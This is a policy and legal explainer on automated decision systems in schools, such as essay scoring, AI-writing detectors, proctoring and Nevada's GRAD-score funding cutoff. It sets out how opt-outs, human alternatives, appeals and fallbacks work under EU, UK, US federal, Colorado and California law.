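# Opt-outs, appeals and fallbacks when automated systems make decisions in schools

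## What schools automate and what can go wrong

Schools, districts and state education departments use software to help make decisions about students. A program may mark an essay, estimate whether a thirteen-year-old will finish high school, or alert an administrator that a student has typed something worrying. An *automated system* is any software whose score, flag, ranking, prediction or recommendation is used in a decision about a student. Some of these systems use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Many do not, and a few are little more than a list of words to look for. Usually a company, the *vendor*, supplies the software, and the school acts on its output.

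The software makes mistakes, as teachers and counselors do. A school can control whether a family may have a person decide instead, and how it finds and corrects wrong decisions.

### The main uses

State testing agencies score essays with programs trained on essays that people have marked. Massachusetts does this on its state test, and in 2025 some of its students received wrong scores. Usually, nobody at the student's school checks the score against the essay before the result goes out. Depending on the state, the score can affect course placement or promotion to the next grade.

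Teachers use AI-writing detectors to estimate the probability that a chatbot wrote a student's assignment. NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025) describes the case of Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a Maryland high school. In September 2025, a teacher gave her a detector result that put the probability of AI use at 30.76 percent for a piece about the music she listens to. Read literally, that figure means it was more than twice as likely that she had not used AI. She told the teacher she had not used it and asked for a check with a different detector. NPR reported that the teacher did not respond and lowered her grade.

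Exam proctoring software uses a webcam to record students taking tests at home and flags moments that look irregular, such as a second voice or a long look away from the screen. Looking down at scratch paper can trigger the same flag as reading hidden notes. The teacher or testing office receives the flagged recording and either accepts the result or opens a misconduct case.

An early-warning score predicts an outcome for a student, most often whether the student will graduate on time. Kentucky uses one from Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company that sells student-record software. Quay-de la Vallee and Duarte, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, describe it in *Algorithmic Systems in Education* (2019). The program combines attendance, behavior, home stability, demographics and other factors into a Graduation Related Analytic Data score, or GRAD score. It also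 calculates an "impact score" for each category, so a counselor can see which ones are lowering the GRAD score. School staff see these scores and may offer the student extra help, but students may never hear of them. Two Wisconsin high-schoolers wrote in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) that they learned of their state's scores only because a reporter contacted them.

Placement systems assign students to schools or programs. In Washington, D.C., families rank schools in a lottery called My School DC, and an algorithm assigns places using those rankings and preferences for siblings and children who live nearby. Quay-de la Vallee and Duarte point out that how much each preference should count is a value judgment. People make that judgment before the lottery runs, and families see only the outcome. The child then enrolls or waits for another place. Admissions software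 at selective schools and universities can rank applicants in a similar way, though an admissions officer usually reads the ranking before the school decides.

Monitoring software scans what students write in school accounts or on social media. The simplest programs flag a post as bullying if it contains any word on a preset list. Others are trained on posts that people have already labeled. An administrator or counselor gets the alert, sometimes after a vendor's employee has looked at it. The student may then face anything from a quiet conversation to a suspension or a visit from the police.

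Weapon detection leaves staff the least time to check an automated result. The software searches camera footage for the shape of a gun and alerts security staff, who may have only moments to judge the image. In October 2025, a system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and police handcuffed the student.

### Who actually decides

A *solely automated decision* takes effect without a person weighing it. In an *assisted decision*, a person decides after seeing the system's output. The D.C. lottery makes solely automated decisions on the day it runs, although people wrote its rules. Ostovitz's lower grade was an assisted decision, since a teacher saw the number and chose to act on it. Early-warning scores are meant for assisted decisions too, but the GRAD score shows how easily a decision can end up being made without a person weighing it.

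*A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) reports that staff in several states use GRAD scores to identify students who need attention. The scores run from 50 to 150 and can change from day to day. In 2023, Nevada also began using them to allocate school funding. Each October 1, the state education department sets a cutoff at the score that separates the lowest fifth of students statewide. Students at or below the cutoff count as "at-risk" and bring their district extra money, unless they already qualify for English-learner or special-education funding. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) puts the extra amount for fiscal year 2025 at about $3,294 per student, which is the base of $9,414 multiplied by 0.35.

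In the 2023–24 school year, students brought in the extra money only if they scored 72 or lower, and the formula had no step for a teacher or counselor to review individual cases. The number of eligible students fell from 288,000 to 63,000. At one group of charter schools, it fell from roughly 1,700 to 45.

State officials had a decent argument for the change. The old count relied on eligibility for subsidized school meals and spread the money so thinly that a student's share would not have paid for much. But no one seems to have chosen the new cutoff on its merits. The founder of Infinite Campus told Lieberman that the company was not qualified to recommend where a state should set it, and Nevada then kept the percentiles that the company's software used.

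Nevada's cut-off is public, but a school counselor can end up applying one that nobody has written down. Suppose a counselor is responsible for 300 students and has one three-hour afternoon to decide who gets tutoring. The software lists the 60 students with the lowest scores. The counselor has three minutes for each, which is about enough time to open an attendance record. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence should raise doubts, makes the counselor even more likely to approve the list unchanged. The counselor spends no time on the other 240 students, so the decision not to offer them tutoring is solely automated, whatever the school's policy calls it.

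From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 pieces of information to score students in grades 6 to 9. Twice a year, each school received a list of its students with a green, yellow or red label beside each name. The state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). So there is no good way to tell how often teachers considered more than the label.

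### Four kinds of failure

Sometimes a system is wrong about one student. Ostovitz's mother met the teacher in mid-November, and the teacher said they had never seen the student's message. The mother told Gaines, who reported the story for NPR, that after the meeting the teacher no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. It took about two months to get to the conversation that settled the matter. Correcting the error didn't require repairing the software, but someone had to look at the student's work and listen to her. The district said that it did not pay for the detector and that it advised teachers in training not to rely on such tools, so automated systems may be in use at a school that never chose them.

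When the same error affects many students, the school, state or vendor has to search for everyone affected and redo those decisions without waiting to be asked. The Markup found that Wisconsin's dropout warnings were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. A successful complaint would have removed only one student's red label, and most of the affected families had no reason to complain because they did not know about the score. Wisconsin removed the scores from school dashboards in October 2023, after the investigation. That stopped new harm but did not by itself change any decisions schools had already made.

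In an outage, the system produces no result, so there is nothing to correct. A test platform may freeze halfway through an exam, or a school placement system may fail the week before families must enroll. Students then need another way to finish the test or get a school place. Staff cannot devise a fair one in an afternoon, so they need a procedure they have already written and practiced.

The last kind is the hardest to notice, because the output is correct but someone uses it for the wrong purpose. Infinite Campus has told Nevada that its predictions are right about 95 percent of the time. Even if that figure is right, the score predicts graduation, but Nevada uses it to decide how much extra money a student's education requires. David Knight, who studies education finance at the University of Washington, told Lieberman there was "zero research" on how much more it costs to teach a student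 with a score of 72 than a student with a different score.

Nearly 17,000 Nevada students lost their at-risk status between 2022–23 and 2023–24 because they no longer met the threshold, according to Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* (2026). The group, which campaigns for a different measure, argues that a student who improves with extra help can lose the funding that paid for it. Tanner and colleagues view the score more favorably because they think it targets need more precisely than a broad category such as poverty does. But they also found that it moved more students in and out of eligibility than would the main alternative, which counts children whose families already receive certain public assistance.

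To fix any of this, the state would have to change what it uses the score for. Recalculating a student's score would not help. The state's Commission on School Funding put the formula back on its agenda in May 2026.

Monitoring software can also drift from its intended purpose. Districts buy it to prevent shootings and self-harm, but *What the White House 'AI Bill of Rights' Means for Education* (Mollenkamp, 2022) describes a Center for Democracy & Technology study that found schools used it more often to punish students than to protect them. The software may correctly flag a swear word that has nothing to do with safety.

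### Opt-out, human alternative, appeal and fallback

Schools have four routes for dealing with these failures, and they differ mainly in when they act.

An *opt-out* lets a family choose, before a decision is made, to have it made without the automated system. The student then gets the *human alternative*, a process run by people, such as a teacher marking the essay that a program would have scored. If there is no working human alternative, opting out just excludes the student.

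In an *appeal*, the student or family asks someone to review a decision after it has been made and to change it if it was wrong. Ostovitz's unanswered message was in effect an appeal.

A *fallback* is the procedure a school switches to when the software is unavailable, when the school withdraws it, or when somebody discovers that it has been producing wrong results. Its use depends on the state of the system, not on a request from a family.

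An appeal suits an error about one student. A fallback suits an outage, or an error so widespread that the school has to stop using the system. An opt-out can spare a student from any of these errors, but only if the family knows about the system beforehand. These three remedies work poorly when someone misuses a correct output. A family can opt out if the school allows it, but cannot easily appeal against a score that is right.

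### The 2022 Blueprint

The four routes appear together in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022. Under the last of its five principles for automated systems, "Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback," people should be able to opt out in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate." They should also get timely help from a person when a system fails, makes an error or affects them in a way they want to contest. The Office named education as a sensitive domain, along with criminal justice, employment and health. In those domains, it wanted a person to consider any high-risk decision before the system acts. The education systems it listed included cheating detectors, online student monitoring, projections of student progress and admissions algorithms.

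The Office tied "where appropriate" to what people can reasonably expect in a given setting, to broad access and to protection from especially harmful effects, but it did not list the school decisions that qualify. It was more specific about what a human process should look like in a technical companion to the principles.

*Accessible* means easy to find and use, whether in person, on paper or by phone. The organization should test this with people who have had trouble with the automated system, since they may be the most likely to need human help. *Equitable* means that the process produces fair outcomes compared with the automated system's and reaches underserved communities. *Maintained* means the human process stays in place for as long as the software does. Anyone who runs the system or interprets its output should have regular training in what the output means and how to counter automation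 bias.

The standard for an *effective* process is the most demanding. If a reviewer overrules the system, the new decision must replace the old one everywhere in the software. The organization must also reverse the consequences of the old decision and take steps to prevent the error from happening again. A school that restored a student's grade but left a misconduct note in the file would not meet this standard.

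The Office also asked organizations to publish how many people request human review, along with the average and longest waits. It wanted a person available immediately when a delay of minutes matters, and gave the example of a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails.

Schools never had to follow the document. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy stated at the front that it was non-binding, did not represent government policy and created no enforceable legal right. Mollenkamp reported that critics called it "toothless" within days, although a privacy advocate at the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomed it as a signal to schools that people should review decisions made by AI tools.

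The Blueprint's standing has since weakened. President Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported. That order was separate from the Blueprint, which had no legal force. But the new administration removed the Blueprint from the White House website at the same time, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025), which also credits it with a strong influence on state and local AI rules. The Conference Board, a business research group, concluded in *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* that the Blueprint was probably no longer operative. The text remains on the archived Biden White House site, and a district can still use it as a model for its own policy, but a family that wants to compel a school to follow any of it has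 to rely on other law.

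## What the law requires schools to offer

Existing law contains parts of the Blueprint's four routes but does not combine all four anywhere. What a family can demand depends on where the school is, who funds it, and whether a person took part in the decision. None of the main laws sets out a fallback procedure for when a school's software fails.

| Law | Schools it binds | Status in December 2026 |
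|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law | Public and private schools in the EU | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Public and private schools in the EU that use certain systems | From December 2, 2027, and later or never for some older systems |
| UK GDPR, as Parliament amended it in 2025 | Public and private schools in the UK | In force, with new rules on automated decisions since February 2026 |
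| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the US student-records law | Schools that receive US Department of Education money | In force |
| Due process under the US Constitution | Public schools | In force |
| US disability law | Public schools, and in part private ones | In force |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Private schools, and arguably public districts | From January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
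| California's automated-decision regulations | Larger for-profit businesses, so very few schools | From January 1, 2027 |

### The GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. A program that refuses a child a school place would almost certainly be making such a decision, but one that picks the next practice problem would not.

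A school may still let software decide if a contract with the family makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the family explicitly consents. Public schools will usually need a law, since consent means little when the child has to attend. A school that relies on contract or consent must let the family give its view, contest the result and have a person intervene. A law that authorizes the system must contain its own safeguards. A non-binding explanatory recital also states that such decisions should not concern children. The school has one month to answer a request and can take two more months if the request is complex.

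In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated result. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

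A school that buys scores is in much the same position as the lender. Suppose it receives 200 flags from its proctoring software and upholds 196 of them. That 98 percent agreement might mean that the flags were accurate or that nobody checked them. The judges did not say what percentage would be too high, and applying their ruling to schools is an inference because the case concerned credit. Still, a school with that record would want notes showing what its staff examined. The duty would normally fall on the school even though the vendor runs the program, because vendors usually process student data on the school's behalf.

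A second ruling, from February 2025, concerns the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm considered something a trade secret, it had to give the material to the regulator or court, which would weigh the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. In a school, a useful explanation might be that a student's 84 percent attendance produced a red label and that 92 percent would have produced a yellow one. A school will struggle to comply if it cannot get this information from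 its vendor.

A disappointing mark is not a data error under either ruling. In *Nowak* (2017), a case brought by a trainee accountant in Ireland, the Court of Justice decided that exam answers and the examiner's comments are personal data, so a candidate can ask to see them. The candidate cannot use the right of correction to change a wrong answer afterward, but could use it if someone had mixed up the scripts.

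Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person actually weighs the decision. A family can still see and correct the data, but the GDPR gives them no general right to have a decision made again if a teacher made it with an automated system's help.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act also covers assisted decisions. It classes four educational uses as high-risk: deciding admission or assigning students to schools, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting prohibited behavior during tests. Essay-scoring and proctoring programs are clearly on the list. An AI-writing detector applied to homework is harder to place because homework is not a test, though a regulator could treat the detector as part of evaluating the work. A system that only performs a narrow procedural task can fall outside the category, unless it profiles students.

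The EU AI Act divides human oversight between the vendor and the school. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them.

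Under Article 86, anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision that a school bases on a high-risk system's output can also obtain a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a teacher made the final decision. But Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation and gives the student no right to a new decision.

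These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, moved the high-risk duties for uses such as education to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private school could therefore buy an essay-scoring program in 2026, leave it largely unchanged and stay outside these rules indefinitely, while a public school with the same program would have until 2030. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so families may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either.

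Since February 2025, the EU has banned schools from using AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers proctoring software marketed as detecting nervousness.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on February 5, 2026. Before then, a school needed one of the three narrow grounds to let software decide alone. Now it can generally do so on any ordinary lawful basis except the Act's new list of "recognised legitimate interests," provided it offers safeguards. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which is important for children with special educational needs because their files often contain health information.

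When a school makes a significant decision about a student with no meaningful human involvement, it must tell the student about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and allow them to contest the result. It does not have to offer an opt-out, so it can run the software first and bring in a person only if the family objects.

The new articles set no deadline for the human intervention. A separate provision, in force since June 19, 2026, requires organizations to acknowledge a data protection complaint within 30 days and then respond without undue delay. A child waiting for a school place could lose a month before anyone considers the substance of the complaint. The access right is also weaker for exams than under *Nowak*, because UK law exempts what candidates write in exams from disclosure.

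For public exams in England, Ofqual, the regulator of GCSEs and A-levels, offers students more protection than data law does. It stated in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work would not comply with its rules. Those rules bind exam boards but don't cover marks teachers give in class.

### The federal baseline in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Families rely on older laws that apply to a school's decisions whether or not software was involved.

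FERPA, passed in 1974, applies to schools that receive money from the US Department of Education, which includes nearly every public school but excludes most private ones below college level. Parents can inspect any education record that the school, or a vendor acting for it, maintains about their child, and the school must show it to them within 45 days. Parents' rights under FERPA pass to the student when the student turns 18 or enters college.

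A parent who thinks a record is inaccurate or misleading can ask the school to amend it. If the school refuses, it must offer a hearing run by someone with no direct interest in the outcome. The parent can present evidence and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The school must then give a written decision with reasons, based only on the evidence from the hearing. A parent who loses can add a statement to the file, which the school must include whenever it discloses the disputed record. The regulations require the decision and the hearing to happen within a "reasonable" time but don't specify a number of days.

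FERPA lets parents challenge inaccurate records, but it does not cover the decisions families most want to change. Its sponsors explained in 1974 that a parent could dispute whether a school had recorded a grade correctly, but not whether the teacher should have given a better one. A federal appeals court took the same view in *Tarka v. Cunningham* (1990), which concerned a university student in Texas. FERPA therefore helps if a program gives an essay a 4 and the school's database shows a 3, but probably not if the program gives a 3 to an essay that deserves a 4. Some errors are harder to classify, such as when a program skips an essay's second page because of a formatting fault. A parent could reasonably argue that the resulting score is an inaccurate record, but the school will call it a grade dispute.

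FERPA also does not cover results that nobody keeps. A parent in the position of Ailsa Ostovitz's mother could ask to see a detector report stored in her daughter's file, but if the teacher pasted the assignment into a website, looked at a percentage and closed the page, there may be no record to inspect. Enforcement is weak as well. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that individuals cannot sue to enforce FERPA's privacy provisions, so a family can only file a complaint with the Department of Education, usually within 180 days.

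Students facing suspension have stronger rights, at least in public schools. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) concerned high-school students in Columbus, Ohio, who had been suspended for up to ten days without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that a public school must tell the student the charge and, if the student denies it, explain its evidence and listen to the student's side. This normally has to happen before the student leaves school, but the school can remove a student who poses a continuing danger first and hold the hearing as soon as practicable. Expulsion or a longer suspension may require more formal procedures.

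A *Goss* hearing can be a few minutes' conversation in a corridor. That is enough to clear up many false flags, since a student can show the assistant principal the joke that set off a monitoring alert. But *Goss* does not give the student a right to question the vendor, examine the software or bring a lawyer to a hearing on a short suspension. The Constitution does not require private schools to hold even this kind of hearing, and a lower grade alone rarely entitles a public school student to one.

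Students with disabilities have the best protection. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), a district may not use any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what program suits them. A district that moved a child out of special education based only on one software score would break that rule, even if the score was accurate. Before changing a child's placement, the district must also give the parents written notice describing each assessment and record it relied on. Parents generally have two years to request a hearing. A case can usually take up to 75 days, with 30 to settle the dispute and 45 for a decision, or longer with extensions. During that time the child normally stays in the existing placement, though there are exceptions for discipline cases. This "stay put" rule is one of the few interim protections written into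 education law.

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act cover disabled students even if they do not need special education. If proctoring software flags a student because of a tic, a public school may have to change how it uses the software, for instance by having a teacher watch the test. Section 504 also requires schools to have people who know the child make placement decisions, using information from several sources. Private schools have fewer duties. A child whose parents choose a private school has no individual right to services under IDEA, and Section 504 applies only if the school takes federal money.

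### Colorado's new rights

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* goes further than federal law for decisions about access to education. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and covers software whose output "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to an education enrollment or opportunity. The output must affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor. The law still applies when a person is involved in the decision.

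The law would cover an admissions ranking or a scholarship score. It excludes classroom personalization, routine academic administration and student support only if they do not materially influence access to an opportunity. For example, the law probably does not apply when a counselor uses an early-warning score to decide whom to call first, but it may apply if the score decides who gets the last place in a tutoring program.

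The school, which the law calls a "deployer," must first give notice that it uses such a system. It can do this by posting a prominent public notice where families deal with the school. If the decision then denies the student an opportunity or materially reduces access to one, the school has 30 days to send a plain-language explanation of the decision and the system's role in it. The school must include instructions for finding out which product and data it used, and for exercising two further rights.

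The first is correction of factual errors in the data, but not of opinions, predictions or scores. A parent can have a wrongly recorded absence removed but cannot demand a different risk score. Correcting the absence may still change the result, because draft rules from August 2026 would let the parent have the decision remade with the correct data.

A family can also ask for meaningful human review, by a trained person with authority to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase that fits schools awkwardly. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lists relevant factors that include the harm, whether it can be reversed, the organization's size, the extra cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The organization would need specific evidence to prove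 that a review was unreasonable. That would be difficult for most schools, because 25 reviews would cost $750 if a reviewer earning $45 an hour spent 40 minutes on each file. The draft would presume that a review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a "basic human need." Its examples concern housing, and it gives no indication that a school place would qualify.

The same draft would require the school to acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Suppose a private high school rejects an applicant on March 1, 2027, and sends its account on the last permitted day, March 31. The parents ask for a review on April 5. The school must acknowledge the request by April 15 and answer it by May 20, which is 80 days after the rejection. By then it may have filled the class. The draft would require the school to suspend the adverse outcome during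 the review "where possible," but the school can hold a seat open only if it has planned to do so.

### The FERPA provision and public districts

A school subject to FERPA can meet many of these duties through procedures it already has. It can send the notices and accounts through its usual FERPA channels, and handle correction and review through its procedures for inspecting and amending records, together with any "district complaint or appeal process." The legislature allows this only if the school offers a reasonable way for a parent or eligible student to request correction and, where applicable, reconsideration.

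A second clause relieves a school of setting up a separate process if it has established "a correction or human review and reconsideration process" to comply with FERPA. How much this excuses is open to argument, but the better reading is that a district may use its existing procedure as long as that procedure can change the decision. A district could claim that it need do nothing more, since every school covered by FERPA must already have a correction process. But a FERPA hearing does not reconsider the merits of a decision, so that reading would nearly abolish the right to human review in the schools most children attend. It would also give the condition about reconsideration little effect.

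The August draft takes the same approach to notices. In one example, a school subject to FERPA uses an automated system and awards a student a scholarship covering half of tuition. The school may use its FERPA channels, but it must still disclose the system's role and the principal reasons, including the student's income and grades. A district that wants to be safe should check whether its complaint procedure covers admissions, placement and scholarships. If it does not, the district should add a way to reach a person with authority over those decisions.

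It is less clear whether a public school district is a deployer. The Colorado General Assembly defined a deployer as a "person doing business in Colorado" and did not name school districts. Colorado's consumer protection act, which includes the new law, defines "person" by listing individuals, companies and other legal or commercial entities, without mentioning government. A district could also argue that running public schools is not doing business.

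The evidence that the law covers public school districts goes beyond its general purpose. Legislators had little reason to mention a "district complaint or appeal process" if no district was covered. They included essential government services among the decisions the law covers. For the correction right, they also set aside an exception in the state's privacy law for certain data held by the state, cities and counties. The rules do not settle the matter, because neither of their education examples is a public district. One is an institution that charges tuition, and the other is a private high school outside FERPA. On balance, a district should plan as if the law covers it. If its appeals already work, complying will require little more than notices and some redrafting.

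There is less doubt about private schools, because Colorado's law has no minimum size and applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. A small private school that takes no federal money cannot use the FERPA provision, so it needs a full process of its own.

### Colorado's rules and the court case

The attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, but they were still proposals at a public hearing on October 26, 2026. The department's revised draft, issued on October 6, would presume that software influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome matched it. This presumption would matter to schools, but Crenshaw (2026) objects to it in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. He argues that it confuses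 correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may reach the same answer independently.

He has a point, but the school could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. Without the presumption, a family would have to prove what an admissions officer was thinking. The Chamber also wants the department to exclude tools that apply a fixed cutoff chosen by people. In a school, that could exclude decisions in which no one reconsiders a student just below the cutoff.

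EPIC, a privacy group that testified at the hearing, made the opposite complaint, that many of the draft rules would let organizations keep avoiding responsibility. Because both sides want changes, schools can plan around the 10-day and 45-day limits, but these may change in the final text.

Colorado may not start enforcing its replacement AI law until well after the law takes effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's earlier AI law, and the Justice Department joined the suit. They argued that the law violated developers' free speech by making them take steps against discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The replacement contains no such duty, so it is uncertain how much of the challenge will carry over. But the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026),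 which paused enforcement of the earlier law, also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session.

Under that order, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction. The attorney general may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the judge decides on the request. If the state adopts the rules on December 31, 2026, xAI must file by January 28, 2027. If the judge then decides on April 1, the protected period ends on April 15, and the state can never investigate or penalize a school for a violation in February.

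Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and the law gives families no new right to sue. Even after the pause, the attorney general must generally give a school 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the school acted knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. According to Crenshaw, the department has also promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The duties still apply from January 1, and a family can cite them in a complaint to the school. Existing discrimination law remains enforceable throughout.

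### California's narrower rules

California's regulations on automated decisions also apply from January 1, 2027, but they implement a consumer privacy law for businesses run for profit. The law therefore generally doesn't cover public districts or nonprofit private schools. It covers a company only if the company has revenue above roughly $28 million a year, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue by selling or sharing such information. The families it protects are therefore mostly customers of large for-profit schools and training companies.

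The rules also apply in fewer situations. They cover a system only when it replaces human decision-making, which means that the company uses the output to make a significant decision without a person who understands the output, reviews it and has the authority to change the result. Significant decisions in education include admission, credentials, suspension and expulsion. If an admissions officer actually reads each file, the decision falls outside these rules, but in Colorado the same officer's use of a ranking could still be covered.

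A covered company must tell people about the system before using it, including how the company would make the decision if they opted out. It must offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the company should stop within 15 business days. It normally has 45 days to respond when someone asks how the system reached its decision.

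Zweifel-Keegan describes an exception for some admissions tools: a company need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the system solely to assess someone's ability to perform for an admission decision, and if the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicants keep their notice and access rights. But a system can work well across 2,000 applicants and still misread one transcript. An applicant rejected because of that error would most need an appeal, yet would have no right under these regulations to ask a person to review the decision.

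### Why courts leave grades to educators

None of these laws makes it easy to challenge a grade on its merits. US judges have explained their reluctance to intervene mostly in university cases, but courts have shown similar caution about schools. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a medical student dismissed for poor clinical work had no right to a formal hearing. A hearing can help settle a question of fact, such as whether a student hid notes in an exam. But judging her clinical work required an expert opinion formed over many observations, and the justices thought a courtroom procedure would not improve it. They also worried that such hearings would turn teachers and students into adversaries.

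The Court explained the limit of this deference in *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985). Judges should not override an academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms that the people responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment." A teacher who copies an essay score from a program without reading the essay seems to fit that description. But a due process claim also needs a protected interest, and one grade seldom qualifies. The student would have a stronger claim if the score came from a state exam that decides promotion or graduation.

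The same issue arises in UK universities over "academic judgement." English courts will hear a claim that a university broke its own procedures, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), but they will not decide what mark a student deserved. Parliament put a similar limit on the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales. The Adjudicator defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so not every decision made by an academic qualifies.

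On that definition, AI marking appears to weaken a university's protection. Marks are left alone because an expert has read the work and formed an opinion. If a program produced the mark and no academic read the script, there is no expert opinion to defer to, and the university would be asking for the same deference to a vendor's software.

Universities can reasonably reply that the judgement belongs to the exam board that adopts the mark. Academics write the marking criteria, check a sample of the program's marks and approve the results at the board. Exam boards have long moderated samples and scaled whole sets of marks, so marking has never depended on one expert's unassisted opinion of one script.

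But the board can mainly use a sample to judge how well the program marks in general. If a department has 400 scripts and its staff read 10 percent of them, 360 students receive a mark for work that no academic has seen. The university can defend its choice of marking method as an academic judgement, but it has a much weaker claim that anyone has judged those students' work. It can fix this by having an academic read the script when a student appeals.

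## Choosing which decisions stay with people and offering an opt-out

Few of these laws specify in advance which decisions a school may hand to software. The school has to choose, ideally before it buys anything, and consider each decision separately, because one program can be used for several. A reading score used to choose tomorrow's practice passage may also help determine whether a child repeats third grade.

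For each decision, the school has four options. It can forbid automation, so that people decide for every student. It can require opt-in, so that staff use the software only for students whose families have agreed. It can allow an opt-out, which makes the software the default but lets a family ask for a person to decide instead. Or it can automate the decision for everyone and offer only an appeal afterward.

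Opt-in and opt-out rules lead to different results only for families who don't reply. Suppose a school writes to 500 families, and 270 agree to the software, 30 refuse and 200 never answer. The school would need to provide the human alternative for 30 students under an opt-out rule and 230 under an opt-in rule, so it should not promise opt-in if it only has enough staff for 30.

### Four tests for each decision

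The right option depends mostly on what the student can lose, whether the school can undo a mistake, what a human process costs, and whether staff can handle one student separately from the rest. The costs below assume staff time at $45 an hour.

| Decision | Stakes | Can the school undo a mistake? | Cost of a human process | Can staff handle one student separately? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
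| Next problem in a math practice tool | Low | Yes, by the next lesson | High for such a small decision | Yes | Automate, with appeal to the teacher |
| Essay score | Depends on its use | Yes, until someone acts on it | $3.75 for five minutes' marking | Yes | Allow an opt-out |
| Gifted-program placement | High | Only in part, once the class has started | $11.25 for 15 minutes with each file | No, because students compete for places | People decide for everyone |
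| Suspension | High | No | Little beyond the hearing a public school already owes | Yes | Forbid automation |

It makes sense to ask first whether a system can handle students separately, because if it can't, the school can't offer opt-in or opt-out. For example, a camera that searches a hallway for guns can't skip one child. The school can still decide not to install the camera, or have a person check each alert before anyone acts.

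Gifted placement raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Suppose 200 children want 40 places. If software ranks 190 of them and a committee judges the ten who opted out, the school must combine the software's ranking with the committee's ten judgments. A generous committee would take places from children whose families did not opt out. Reading all 200 files would take 50 hours and cost $2,250, which is not much for a decision that may shape several years of schooling. People overlook able children too, especially if the process starts with teachers' nominations, so a district might let software add children to the committee's list but never remove any.

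An essay score is harder to classify because its stakes depend on how it is used. If the score only goes into a report on the district's writing program, even an opt-out is more than students need. If a student needs a 4 to enter honors English, a 3 from the scoring software can keep the student out of that course for a year. The district could then have people read every essay scored within a point of the cutoff and keep the opt-out for the rest.

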